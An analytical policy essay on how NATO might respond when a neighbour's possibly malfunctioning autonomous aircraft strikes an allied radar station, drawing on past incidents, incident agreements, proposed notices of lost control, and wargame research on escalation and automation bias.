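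Those who favour restraint fear a chain of events that no government wants. Rubio described an incident that causes casualties, "creates an internal dynamic in one of these countries" and draws that country into the war. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said many allies felt that the risk of escalation was becoming more immediate. Digi24's *NATO, divizată în privința dorinței Poloniei de a intercepta rachetele rusești* reports that Germany's Johann Wadephul said NATO's task was to defend every inch of allied territory, no more and no less. Rutte denied that restraint meant doing nothing. He said in Lidovky.cz's *Nezdráháme se reagovat na Rusko, ale děláme to skrytě* that NATO chose for itself when and how to respond, and that the consequences it imposed on Russia were considerable.

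The next day, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, gave this side some support by saying that shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine would force Russia to take "symmetrical actions". He did not say what these would be, but he claimed that Ukraine was using European airspace to attack Russia, so he might have meant that Russia would fire at Ukrainian drones over allied territory.

The governments that wanted action think restraint is dangerous because Russia learns from it that incursions have no consequences. Estonia's Margus Tsahkna warned that without firm red lines Russia would continue to "push and push", according to the French site Entrevue. Sikorski wanted the allies to anticipate threats instead of waiting for them. Gerlinde Niehus, a former NATO official, told Politico that destroying missiles clearly headed for allied territory would show a determination that Putin understands.

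Incursions continued both after allies shot drones down and after Romania held its fire, so the record does not show which side is right, as with requests for Article 4 talks. The sides disagree partly about whether a wider war, which is unlikely on any given day, matters more than the incursions already happening. This helps explain why the countries nearest the missiles tend to want action, though Norway, which borders Russia, is cautious.

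### If the machine was out of control

If the neighbour's aircraft really was out of control, a threat can at most make the neighbour more careful, as with a stray missile. It might move exercises away from the border, or fit its aircraft with an independent device that ends the flight when the radio link fails.

The allies should penalise a government for carelessness, not for admitting that it lost control of a weapon. If a government that admits this faces the same punishment as one that ordered an attack, it gains nothing by admitting it. Next time it may stay silent while the aircraft is still in the air, and the ally will lose minutes of warning. The allies could instead demand compensation whatever the cause, and offer to lift other measures sooner if the government shares its logs and grounds all aircraft of that type.

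Air defence, by contrast, works without persuading anyone. An interceptor can stop a lost drone as well as a hostile one. So if Russia meant no harm, Kukuła's complaint about accidental threats is just as strong, but Tsahkna's warning about red lines is much weaker.

The case for restraint also changes if the owner says it cannot control the machine. Shooting it down should anger the owner less than shooting down a machine on a mission. The owner might even ask for it, and could allow allied pilots to fire on its side of the border, much as Ukraine has invited them to do. Without that consent, intercepting the drone there would be far more provocative than the Polish idea, because it would send weapons into the airspace of the country that owns the drone. Threatening moves also become riskier, because a government that has just lost control of a weapon may fear retaliation, and its commanders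 may misread an allied alert.

The neighbour might be lying, so the council has reason to begin with measures that would be useful after either a deliberate strike or a fault. These include radar cover, air defence and a demand for the logs.

### The first hour, day and week of the radar station case

In the first hour, commanders would act on the authority they already hold. The regional air operations centre would send up fighters, alert ground-based defences and treat any other uncrewed aircraft from the same direction as a threat that forces may shoot down over allied soil. Civil controllers would clear the airspace near the border, which protects airliners and leaves fewer harmless objects on the radar. The government would warn residents by phone, as Romania did on the night of the Galați crash.

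Someone also has to cover the gap the destroyed radar left. In November 2026 the AWACS was flying from Lithuania about a week after the missiles arrived, so commanders would have to begin with whatever aircraft and mobile radars were close by. Officers should save every radar and radio recording before a system overwrites it, and police should guard the wreckage. Someone has to ask the neighbour at once whether more aircraft are in the air. No minister should name a cause yet, and nobody should fire across the border unless more attacks are coming and nothing else can stop them.

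The Council would meet during the first day, probably at the ally's request under Article 4. In a short statement, it could mourn the two dead, hold the neighbour responsible for its aircraft and say that the cause is unknown. It could ask the neighbour to ground all aircraft of that type, preserve their command logs and let allied specialists see the logs. SACEUR could send a surveillance aircraft and a few air defence units, and announce at the same time the conditions for their return. Allies with similar drones would check them for parts shared with the neighbour's aircraft and ground them if they found any.

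General readiness should stay where it is unless intelligence shows the neighbour preparing for more, for example by dispersing its aircraft or moving missile units. If the neighbour's other forces are quiet, a general alert would add little protection and might provoke them. Some governments would call this too timid after two deaths, and they would have a point if those forces were behaving oddly.

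By the end of the first week the specialists should know the type of weapon and whether its memory survived, though probably not why it struck. The Council should have set a date for returning to the matter, so that delay does not become the decision. What it does then would depend mainly on how the neighbour has behaved:

| Position after a week | What the allies could do |
|---|---|
| The neighbour has grounded the type, and its logs match the wreckage and the ally's recordings | Send the extra fighters home, keep the radar cover until the ally has a new station, and negotiate compensation |
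| The evidence suggests jamming or hijacking by somebody else | Keep the defences, check allied drones for the same weakness, and investigate the third party before naming it |
| The neighbour refuses to share anything or keeps flying the type near the border | Keep the reinforcements, demand changes to its flights, and consider sanctions |
| Good evidence shows that someone in the neighbour's forces ordered the strike | Raise readiness, find out whether the government knew, and discuss Article 5 |

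The third position would be the hardest for the Council. A refusal would not prove guilt, and the 32 governments would probably disagree about what it meant. They could still agree to keep the air defences in place, because weapons of that type would be flying near the border with an unexplained fault.

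## Hotlines, incident agreements and notices of lost control

On the evening of 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, and it took two days to acknowledge this. The missile was not autonomous, but the incident is closer to the radar station case than any of the Russian incursions are, because India admitted that its weapon had crossed a border unintentionally and Pakistan had to decide whether to believe it.

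Pakistani radar picked up the missile, a supersonic BrahMos, over northern India at 6:43 pm. It seemed to be heading for an Indian test range, then turned and crossed the border. It came down less than four minutes later near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. It damaged some property but hurt nobody, and Pakistan's military said it was unarmed.

The Indian and Pakistani armies have a telephone hotline between their directors of military operations that their staffs use routinely, but India did not use it on the night of the launch. The next evening Pakistan's military spokesman showed journalists the missile's track and asked India to explain. On 11 March India said that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused the launch, and called the incident deeply regrettable. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation. India held its own instead, and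 in August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Even a government that truthfully reports an accident may therefore give the wrong cause at first.

India and Pakistan had several agreements that almost covered the accident. A 2005 agreement requires notice of ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and this was not a test. A 2007 agreement concerns accidents with nuclear weapons, and the missile was conventional. A 1991 agreement requires each side to promptly investigate an accidental airspace violation and report the results, but the two governments wrote it with aircraft in mind.

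Pakistan had several reasons to hold back. Only one missile had come, it had not exploded, and no Indian forces were moving. A ceasefire in disputed Kashmir had held for a year. Bloomberg reported a week later that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return but stopped because its first assessment suggested something had gone wrong. Pakistan's restraint depended on luck as well as judgement. In May 2025, during a four-day conflict, India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. Had the accident happened that week, Pakistan would have had little reason to treat it as one. The fighting ended with a call on the hotline that India had not used in 2022.

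### A pilotless fighter over NATO

In an older case, on 4 July 1989, a Soviet pilot ejected from a MiG-23 fighter shortly after taking off in Poland, believing the engine had failed. The engine recovered, and the aircraft flew on by itself for about 900 kilometres, crossing East Germany and then NATO territory in West Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. American F-15 pilots intercepted it and saw that the cockpit was empty. It ran out of fuel and crashed into a house near Kortrijk in Belgium, killing a teenager.

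Belgium's foreign minister, Mark Eyskens, complained that the Soviet Union had given no warning during the hour or more that NATO radar tracked the aircraft. He also said it had been slow to say whether the aircraft carried nuclear or toxic weapons. Moscow later paid Belgium about $685,000 in compensation. The Soviet command may have believed that the aircraft had fallen into the Baltic Sea, in which case it would not have known to give a warning until NATO told it otherwise.

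The allies did not treat the flight as an attack. The intercepting pilots could see that the cockpit was empty, which was clear evidence of lost control, and relations with Moscow were improving. Drones never carry a crew, so pilots who intercept one cannot tell from its lack of a crew whether its owner has lost control. A warning from the owner would therefore matter more for the aircraft in the radar station case than it would have for the MiG.

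### What existing agreements require

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must also make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. This notification is very nearly a notice of lost control, but the agreement applies only to nuclear weapons.

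The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea sets rules for everyday behaviour. Ships must keep clear of each other's formations, and aircraft must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with caution and must not simulate attacks. After a collision or other damage, the two navies exchange information through their attachés. Several other NATO members, including Britain, Germany and Norway, signed similar agreements with Moscow. Poland, Romania and the Baltic states, where most of the recent drones have strayed, did not sign one.

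The Soviet and American military chiefs signed another agreement, on preventing dangerous military activities, three weeks before the MiG crashed. It covers forces that enter the other side's territory by accident or through force majeure, and it sets out radio frequencies and signals for making contact. It also restricts interference with command networks that could injure people or damage equipment. This restriction could cover some jamming.

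In Europe, the broadest commitment is in the Vienna Document, a set of military transparency measures agreed by the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia and all NATO members. Under its clause on hazardous incidents, a state whose forces are involved in such an incident should quickly give the other states the information it has. An affected state may ask for clarification and should get a prompt answer. The clause does not require a crew to be involved, so it would fit the radar station case well if both countries belonged to the OSCE.

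| Instrument | What it requires after an accident | Does it cover uncrewed craft? | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, nuclear accidents | Immediate notice, and every effort to disarm or destroy the weapon | Only if a nuclear weapon is involved | Between Russia and the United States; unlimited duration |
| 1972, incidents at sea | Exchange of information about collisions and damage | No; it defines aircraft as "manned" | Between Russia and the United States; renews itself unless one side ends it |
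| 1989, dangerous military activities | Contact between the forces involved, to end the incident peacefully | Arguably, as equipment, but the procedures assume a crew | Between Russia and the United States; no fixed end |
| Vienna Document, hazardous incidents | Quick information and prompt answers | Yes, if a state's forces are involved | A political commitment that Russia has largely stopped honouring |

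The Vienna Document has the widest scope of these agreements but is the weakest in practice. In February 2022 Ukraine used another of its clauses to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering on its border. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed, and then it invaded. Since 2023 Russia has also stayed out of the yearly exchange of military data. A neighbour that wanted the allies to believe its account of an incident could still report it under the document on the first day, and they could treat its willingness to do so as some evidence that the account was true.

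### The collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters flew close to an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea and dumped fuel on it. One then hit the drone's propeller, and the operators had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had manoeuvred sharply and lost height.

Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that the Russian fighter's behaviour would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. He concludes that governments should extend such agreements to uncrewed craft. But *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that better rules would probably not have prevented the collision, because the Russian pilots were harassing the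 drone on purpose. The two points are compatible, because a rule that covered the drone would have made it easier to say what Russia had done wrong but would not have made Russia less willing to do it.

The episode ended quietly for other reasons. Nobody died, and the American and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, as did their top military officers. On 16 March the United States released video from the drone's camera, which showed a fighter approaching and the damaged propeller afterwards. The owner of the aircraft that hit the radar station might have similar footage that it could release as quickly.

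### Contacts between NATO and Russia

NATO and Russia have tended to cut off military contacts when they most needed them. Carnegie Endowment (2016) pointed out that the two sides did so over Kosovo in 1999, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and that each treated the contacts as a privilege it could withdraw. In 2021 NATO expelled members of Russia's mission, and Russia responded by forcing out the staff of NATO's military liaison office in Moscow. Formal political dialogue stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

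The United States and Russia set up a telephone line between their militaries in 2022 to avoid clashes around Ukraine, but by that November they had used it only once, according to Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*. A senior American defence official said it was not "an all-purpose complaint line". Alexander Vershbow, a former American ambassador to Moscow, contrasted it with the much busier line in Syria, where both air forces flew in the same skies. Officers seem to use a line often when they need it for daily work.

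In November 2024, when relations were very bad, Russia's top officer, General Valery Gerasimov, called his American counterpart to give notice of missile launches in the eastern Mediterranean, where American and NATO warships were nearby (ABC News' *Russia's top military officer gave his US counterpart advance notice*). But announcing a planned exercise is much easier than admitting to having lost control of a weapon.

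In February 2026 the United States and Russia agreed in Abu Dhabi to restore the high-level military dialogue they had suspended in 2021 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). General Alexus Grynkewich, who is both SACEUR and commander of American forces in Europe, leads the American side. An analysis in The Moscow Times (2026) says he is not Gerasimov's direct counterpart, but that his command of those forces is a reason to give him the job.

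It is hard to say how much they have used this channel. In August a spokesman for NATO's military headquarters said that several channels with Russia were open and that Grynkewich was willing to talk to Gerasimov, but refused to say whether the two had spoken (Digi24's *NATO şi Moscova riscă un război accidental în lipsa dialogului*). In late October Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, said that Russia and NATO had an emergency channel and used it as needed, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026). Vedomosti (2026) reported on 10 November that Grynkewich had spoken of progress on military questions in the Abu Dhabi talks. A week later he told an Italian newspaper that the channels should stay open to prevent misunderstandings, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru (2026).

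The American envoy Jared Kushner seemed less satisfied with the existing arrangements. On 26 November Kommersant quoted him as saying that after the war Russia, NATO and Europe would need emergency hotlines and a form of contact that nobody could cut off. The two statements are compatible, because Grushko was saying that a line exists and Kushner was asking for an organised system that would keep working through the next dispute.

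Other allies do not necessarily know what is said on the American line. Before the foreign ministers' meeting of 2 December 2026, several allies hoped that Grynkewich would brief them on recent military contacts with Russia about reducing risks. According to two diplomats cited by ERR, he did not. If Russia warned him of a runaway drone, his two posts would let him pass the warning to every air operations centre in the alliance within minutes. But if he discussed the cause of an incident with Moscow in confidence, the other 31 governments on the Council might have to judge Russia's account without having heard it.

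### Channels between the United States and China

China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but it failed during a dispute over an uncrewed craft. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across North America. On 3 February, a day after Washington made this public, China's foreign ministry said that the balloon was a civilian research airship blown far off course, and that China regretted the accident. The United States shot it down the next day. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then tried to call his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined the call.

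General Mark Milley, then America's most senior officer, later said that strong winds had probably pushed the balloon off its path, though he still called it a spy balloon. So China may have told the truth about losing control but lied about the balloon's purpose, and the lie discredited the rest of its account. China had also said nothing while the balloon was over Alaska and Canada, when a warning would have been most convincing.

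CNAS argues that China sees military links as a reward for good American behaviour, whereas Washington finds them most useful when relations are worst. The two governments held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels to calm any problems. None of these steps created a procedure for reporting an accident with an autonomous weapon.

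### What the Geneva talks and civilian schemes leave out

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had to draft elements of a possible agreement by consensus before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026. The convention governs the use of weapons in armed conflict, so any protocol attached to it would probably not cover an accident during a peacetime exercise.

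The group's work could still make accidents less likely. In a report agreed in 2023, it said that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack and the time and area in which it operates. These rules cover the design and use of weapons but not whom a government should contact when the limits fail.

The same is true of the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in The Hague in 2023. States that endorse it should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they have not promised to notify neighbouring states.

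Civilian rules for reporting AI accidents exclude weapons. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, but it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the same model ran a delivery service and a military drone fleet, the AI Office might therefore receive a report of a serious accident only if it involved the delivery service.

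### Proposals for an autonomous incidents agreement

The fullest proposal for filling this gap is modeled on the 1972 agreement. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre call for an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and the sea. Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, took up the idea in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* (2023). She argues that states have no established protocol for an accident involving an autonomous system and should agree on one before they need it.

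Horowitz and Scharre base the agreement on outward behaviour because other states can use radar to check whether a drone kept its distance, but cannot inspect its code. They also draw on the law of naval prizes, which governed how warships and privateers could treat other vessels in wartime. Governments could not reach their captains for months at a time, so they wrote the rules in advance. The comparison is useful but limited because, unlike an autonomous weapon, a captain could read the rules and think about them.

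The best rules would be self-enforcing, because breaking them would hurt the side that did so. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a state announcing that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will fire back. If everyone adopted that rule, no machine that followed it would start a fight. The rule works less well when machines malfunction, since a faulty sensor might register an attack that never happened and cause a drone to fire.

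#### Signals from the machine

An uncrewed aircraft could signal what it is and what state it is in. Horowitz and Scharre suggest using paint, lights or a radio broadcast to indicate how autonomous a system is, but they note that such a signal is voluntary and easy to falsify. According to CNAS's later report, outsiders can readily verify a drone's position, speed, markings and broadcasts, but not whether it is autonomous or remotely controlled, or what it will do if attacked.

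A distress signal seems more promising than a label for autonomy. American air traffic controllers already reserve a transponder code, 7400, for uncrewed aircraft that have lost their control link. An armed drone on exercise could automatically broadcast a similar code when it stopped receiving commands. No army would want this in wartime, because the signal would give away the drone's position, but in peacetime it would have few drawbacks. It would also reach the ally's radar operators without passing through either government.

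#### Limits on where and how armed drones fly

Shugart proposes areas where uncrewed craft would fly only unarmed. He doubts that China and the United States would agree on permanent ones, but either could announce such an area when tension rose. On a land border the rule could be simpler, such as no armed drones within 50 kilometres during an exercise. That would not stop every runaway aircraft, but it would give the other side more time, and the ally could check compliance itself by radar.

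CNAS also wants China and the United States to avoid blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link, and to provide working radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach uncrewed ones. As Shugart notes, the two countries' 2014 understanding warns commanders against shining lasers at people but does not mention such interference, and its definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. A promise not to jam would be hard to keep near a war, as the Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states show, but it could hold between countries at peace.

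#### Logs and joint inquiries

Pakistan requested a joint inquiry in 2022 after the accident, when India had every reason to refuse. An agreement could settle in advance whether a joint inquiry will be held. Under civil aviation rules, which offer a model, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it may send representatives. These rules exempt military aircraft, and armed forces would want to protect more secrets than an airline does, but a small team of named specialists could examine the relevant minutes of a log on agreed terms.

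The owner could also protect the logs before anyone agrees to share them, by computing a digital fingerprint of the files, called a hash, and sending it to the ally within the hour. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but changing a single character in the files would produce a different one. If the owner released the logs a month later, the ally could check that nobody had altered them since the owner sent the hash. This check would not expose logs that the owner had forged before the strike.

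### What the CNAS exercise found

Experts tested some of these proposals in a scenario exercise that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, written by a participant whose organisation had helped fund the project, describes the scenario. It was set in 2030, with China holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The United States sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides deployed large numbers of autonomous craft. The organisers divided the participants into groups, gave each a different set of measures to assume the United States and China had agreed before the crisis, and asked how events might unfold.

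The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China rejected them, or accepted and then broke them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart told the outlet that the United States would give away little by doing so, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway, and that a public declaration would put pressure on Beijing. Breaking Defense compares following the rules without China to driving carefully, which lowers the risk of a crash even when others drive badly.

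Shugart also reports from the exercise that the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when either side might set them aside. Governments might then want to use uncrewed craft aggressively, because losing a machine angers the public less than losing a crew. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to show resolve without killing anyone. This would make accidents harder to recognise, since a drone's misbehaviour could easily be deliberate.

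This was a single exercise about two rivals at sea, and it recorded experts' predictions. It is reasonable support for adopting rules early if they are easy to implement, but only weak support for any particular rule. The case for unilateral adoption carries over well to Europe. NATO is planning thousands of drones along its eastern frontier, and the allies could promise now to tell Russia and Belarus when a drone strays, whether or not those countries promise the same.

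### How a notice of lost control might work

Shugart's proposal includes a way for a state to report that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. He does not specify the message, but officers on duty in an air operations centre would probably want to know the type of aircraft, its last known position, height, speed and course, its remaining fuel, whether it is armed and what its sensors are set to detect. They would also want to know whether its operators have tried to recall it, whether other aircraft might have the same problem, and whether the owner would object if they shot it down.

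How useful a notice is depends on how fast the weapon is flying. If the crew of a propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour lost contact with it 60 kilometres from the border and reported this at once, the ally would have 20 minutes before the drone crossed. In the Galați incident, the Romanian pilots had four minutes after the drone crossed the border. India's missile was in the air for only about seven minutes, so a call could hardly have helped Pakistan stop it. But India could have used a call to explain what had happened while Pakistan was still deciding whether to fire back.

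The notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights, having told Russia about it weeks before. The message never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. After a loss of control, there would be no time for a foreign ministry to forward the notice, so it should go directly from one air operations centre to the other, with a copy to the diplomats. It would also help to test the line routinely and to use a form that officers can complete without a translator.

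Governments would need a threshold for giving notice. Drones often lose their links, especially near jamming, and most then land, return or crash harmlessly. If every lost link required a call, officers would soon stop paying attention. A workable rule might require notice only when an armed aircraft has stopped responding and could reach the border on its remaining fuel.

An honest government might still hesitate to report a runaway weapon, because doing so would reveal a weakness to a possible enemy and give its critics an admission of fault. The agreement could therefore state that giving notice does not mean accepting legal liability, much as the United States paid compensation for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 without admitting liability.

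### Whether a guilty state could hide behind the notice

The main objection to these measures is that a state which had ordered an attack would also send a notice of lost control, and the agreement would give it a respectable excuse. The objection is right about a claim made without supporting evidence, which in the earlier calculation hardly lowered the probability that the strike was deliberate. Horowitz and Scharre likewise argue that signals in general are believable only if states have strong reasons to send true ones and few reasons to send false ones.

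A notice of lost control is more convincing when it would help the defenders stop a real attack. If the neighbour reported the aircraft's position accurately 15 minutes before it reached the radar station, the defenders would have their best chance of shooting it down, so a government that wanted the radar destroyed would be foolish to send such a notice. It could instead send one a minute before impact, too late to help. The allies should therefore compare the time of the message with the time their own radar detected the aircraft leaving its expected path, and ask the neighbour to explain any long delay.

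Help in destroying the machine is good evidence for the same reason. The neighbour could provide a continuous position from its own radar, reveal the frequencies the aircraft uses, send its own fighters after it, or invite allied pilots to shoot at it on the neighbour's side of the border. The last two are especially hard to fake because they might bring the aircraft down. A guilty government could offer such help and count on the defence failing, but it would risk the whole operation.

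Records that are hard to forge, such as logs that match the ally's own recordings, come later and can support or undermine the first impression. Compensation is the weakest evidence of innocence. Compensation for two deaths and a radar station might cost a government a few tens of millions of dollars, which a state that wanted a gap in the ally's defences might willingly pay. The money matters to the families and the ally whatever the cause, but the allies would learn more from steps that reduce the neighbour's military strength, such as grounding every aircraft of that type.

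A state might also use the procedure to probe defences, by letting one drone stray, reporting it and watching how the ally responds. A single case would be hard to tell from an accident. To discourage repetition, the agreement could require the owner to ground that type of drone after a second notice and keep it away from the border until specialists from both sides had seen the repair. This would apply whether or not the owner was lying about losing control.

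The allies would also have to avoid assuming the opposite, that a state which sent no notice must be guilty. India had a working hotline but stayed silent for two days after a real accident, and the Soviet Union may not have known that its fighter was still flying.

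## What wargames and experiments show about escalation after a machine's error

The notices, inquiries and rules described so far help only if governments have time to use them and leaders stay calm enough to want to. Wargames give some support to the common claim that autonomous weapons escalate a crisis faster than a council can meet. They give more support to the claim that people react less strongly to losing a machine than to losing a crew. People are also often said to react less strongly to being hit by a machine than by a crewed weapon, but none of the studies below tests how a government reacts when another country's machine kills its people by accident.

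### Escalation at machine speed

RAND, an American research organisation, tested the first claim in a wargame published in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game's designer, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated its region, while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power, and all sides had autonomous weapons. Wong's team wanted to know whether a crisis would escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

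RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems in this game led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said that the machines escalated in ways the human players did not expect and could not manage. The players may have contributed, because they changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. Giving a weapon more freedom to fire can make a threat more believable, but it also makes the threat harder to withdraw.

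Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. But the fighting killed people, and Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

RAND calls the study exploratory, and its lessons come from a single game set in an imagined future, which can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it would happen. In the game's conflict, several countries' machines faced each other, whereas in the radar station case one aircraft hits one target and explodes. The exchange would continue at machine speed only if the ally's weapons fired back automatically and the neighbour's weapons then did the same.

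The Council would meet too late to interrupt such an exchange. RAND's result is therefore mainly a reason for allies to be careful about what they let weapons do without human approval. NATO's plan for its eastern frontier requires a person to approve every attack, which would put a human decision between the first strike and the second. That helps only if the person has reliable information and time to think.

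RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially of de-escalation. Suppose the neighbour sends two fighters to chase its runaway aircraft. A human controller who has just received a call about the runaway might recognise the fighters as help, but software that counts armed aircraft approaching the border might classify them as a second wave of attackers.

### Losing a drone and losing a crew

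Türkiye shot down a stray Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Türkiye shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, MIT political scientist Lin-Greenberg (2022) begins with these two cases and asks whether Russia responded differently because the drone had no crew.

In one wargame, 28 people with military experience formed seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at an American air operations centre. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams, chosen at random, were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three were told that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died.

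None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. Players on these teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. An army colonel on one of them said that the gloves were off, and two of the teams also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

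Seven games is a very small sample, but all three teams whose aircrew died chose strikes, and none of the other four did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to choose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the players all worked from an American point of view and no real lives depended on their choices.

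A survey of 158 American officers supports the result. In the games, every loss of a crewed aircraft killed four people, so the teams might have been reacting only to the deaths. In the survey, Lin-Greenberg also varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. Even when the pilot survived, officers chose harsher responses after the loss of a crewed aircraft than after the loss of an uncrewed one.

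In the radar station case, these findings can help in deciding whether to shoot down the neighbour's aircraft before it strikes. They suggest the neighbour would probably not retaliate for the loss of an uncrewed aircraft, particularly one it had already reported as out of control. This strengthens the argument for giving pilots more freedom to fire at uncrewed aircraft than at crewed ones.

Dangerous incidents may not become rarer overall even if states show restraint after each one. In another of his wargames, Lin-Greenberg found players more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave, adds that leaders may start confrontations more readily when they risk only machines. Confrontations would then be more frequent but usually less intense. MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes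 him as saying that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". If a drone incident were a fifth as likely to lead to fighting as one with a crewed aircraft, but happened ten times as often, the total risk would double.

Lin-Greenberg's theory suggests that, after the strike on its radar station, the ally would behave more like the teams in these games that lost a crew than those that lost only a drone. He argues that losing a machine leads to restraint because it causes little anger and creates little need to weaken the rival afterwards. The strike killed two of the ally's people and destroyed its radar, so the ally would probably be angrier and see more need to weaken the rival.

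### When a team's own weapon kills by mistake

In the experiment closest to the radar station case, the weapon that went wrong belonged to the players' own side. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts and divided them into 48 teams, which played advisers to the American president. The teams had to recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon while an American aircraft carrier and its escorts faced a large number of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait.

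Regardless of what the teams recommended, the president then used the weapon, which misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. The organisers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended and asked for a plan. In some teams' scenarios China was trying to escalate, while in others it wanted to maintain the status quo.

China's behaviour affected the teams' choices. The organisers also varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training, but neither had a detectable effect. This suggests that the neighbour in the radar station case would watch closely how the ally and the Council reacted in the first hours. It also gives some reason to doubt that officials would weigh a weapon's test record as heavily as engineers would.

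Teams that knew their own weapon was at fault often still acted aggressively. About 65 percent of the teams that had been restrained before the accident were aggressive after it (an uncertain figure, with a range of about 50 to 78 percent), compared with 94 percent of those that had already been aggressive. Under the researchers' classification of the available actions, a team could count as aggressive without opening fire. The president had also told the teams to put the lives of American service members first and avoiding escalation third. Even so, an ally could be wrong to expect an embarrassed owner to back down.

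Every team in this experiment dealt with a machine's mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether teams would have chosen differently after a human mistake. No one played the Chinese leaders, who would have had to decide how to interpret an American claim that the deaths were accidental.

Research on blame helps only a little. *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2015 survey experiment by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, found that people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused harm, and also blamed its designers and programmers. If voters in the allied country thought the same way, the neighbour's president could not escape blame by pointing to the software. But people who blame a government may not want to bomb its airfield, and Walsh did not ask about retaliation by the country that had been hit.

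### Advisers who trust the screen too much

An ambassador would rely on officers and analysts to understand the radar station strike, and they would rely on software to identify aircraft and estimate where they are going. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even when it is right.

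Trusting a machine and overriding it can both kill people. In 2003, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado after trusting a system that was wrong. The crew of the Vincennes went against a system that was right, so a rule that people should always defer to the machine would have helped only in that case.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who proposed the incident agreements described earlier, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and trained officers may do better. But many ministers and ambassadors probably know only a little about AI, and Horowitz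 and Kahn found that people with that level of knowledge were the most likely to over-trust it.

The 32 delegations would probably not catch this kind of error by requiring consensus if they all received an assessment from the same software. A figure such as "82 percent likely to be deliberate" could also look more reliable than an analyst's tentative written assessment, even if nobody had tested the software on this kind of accident. The council would be safer if SACEUR's briefing separated what the sensors recorded from what the software inferred.

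### Language models in command

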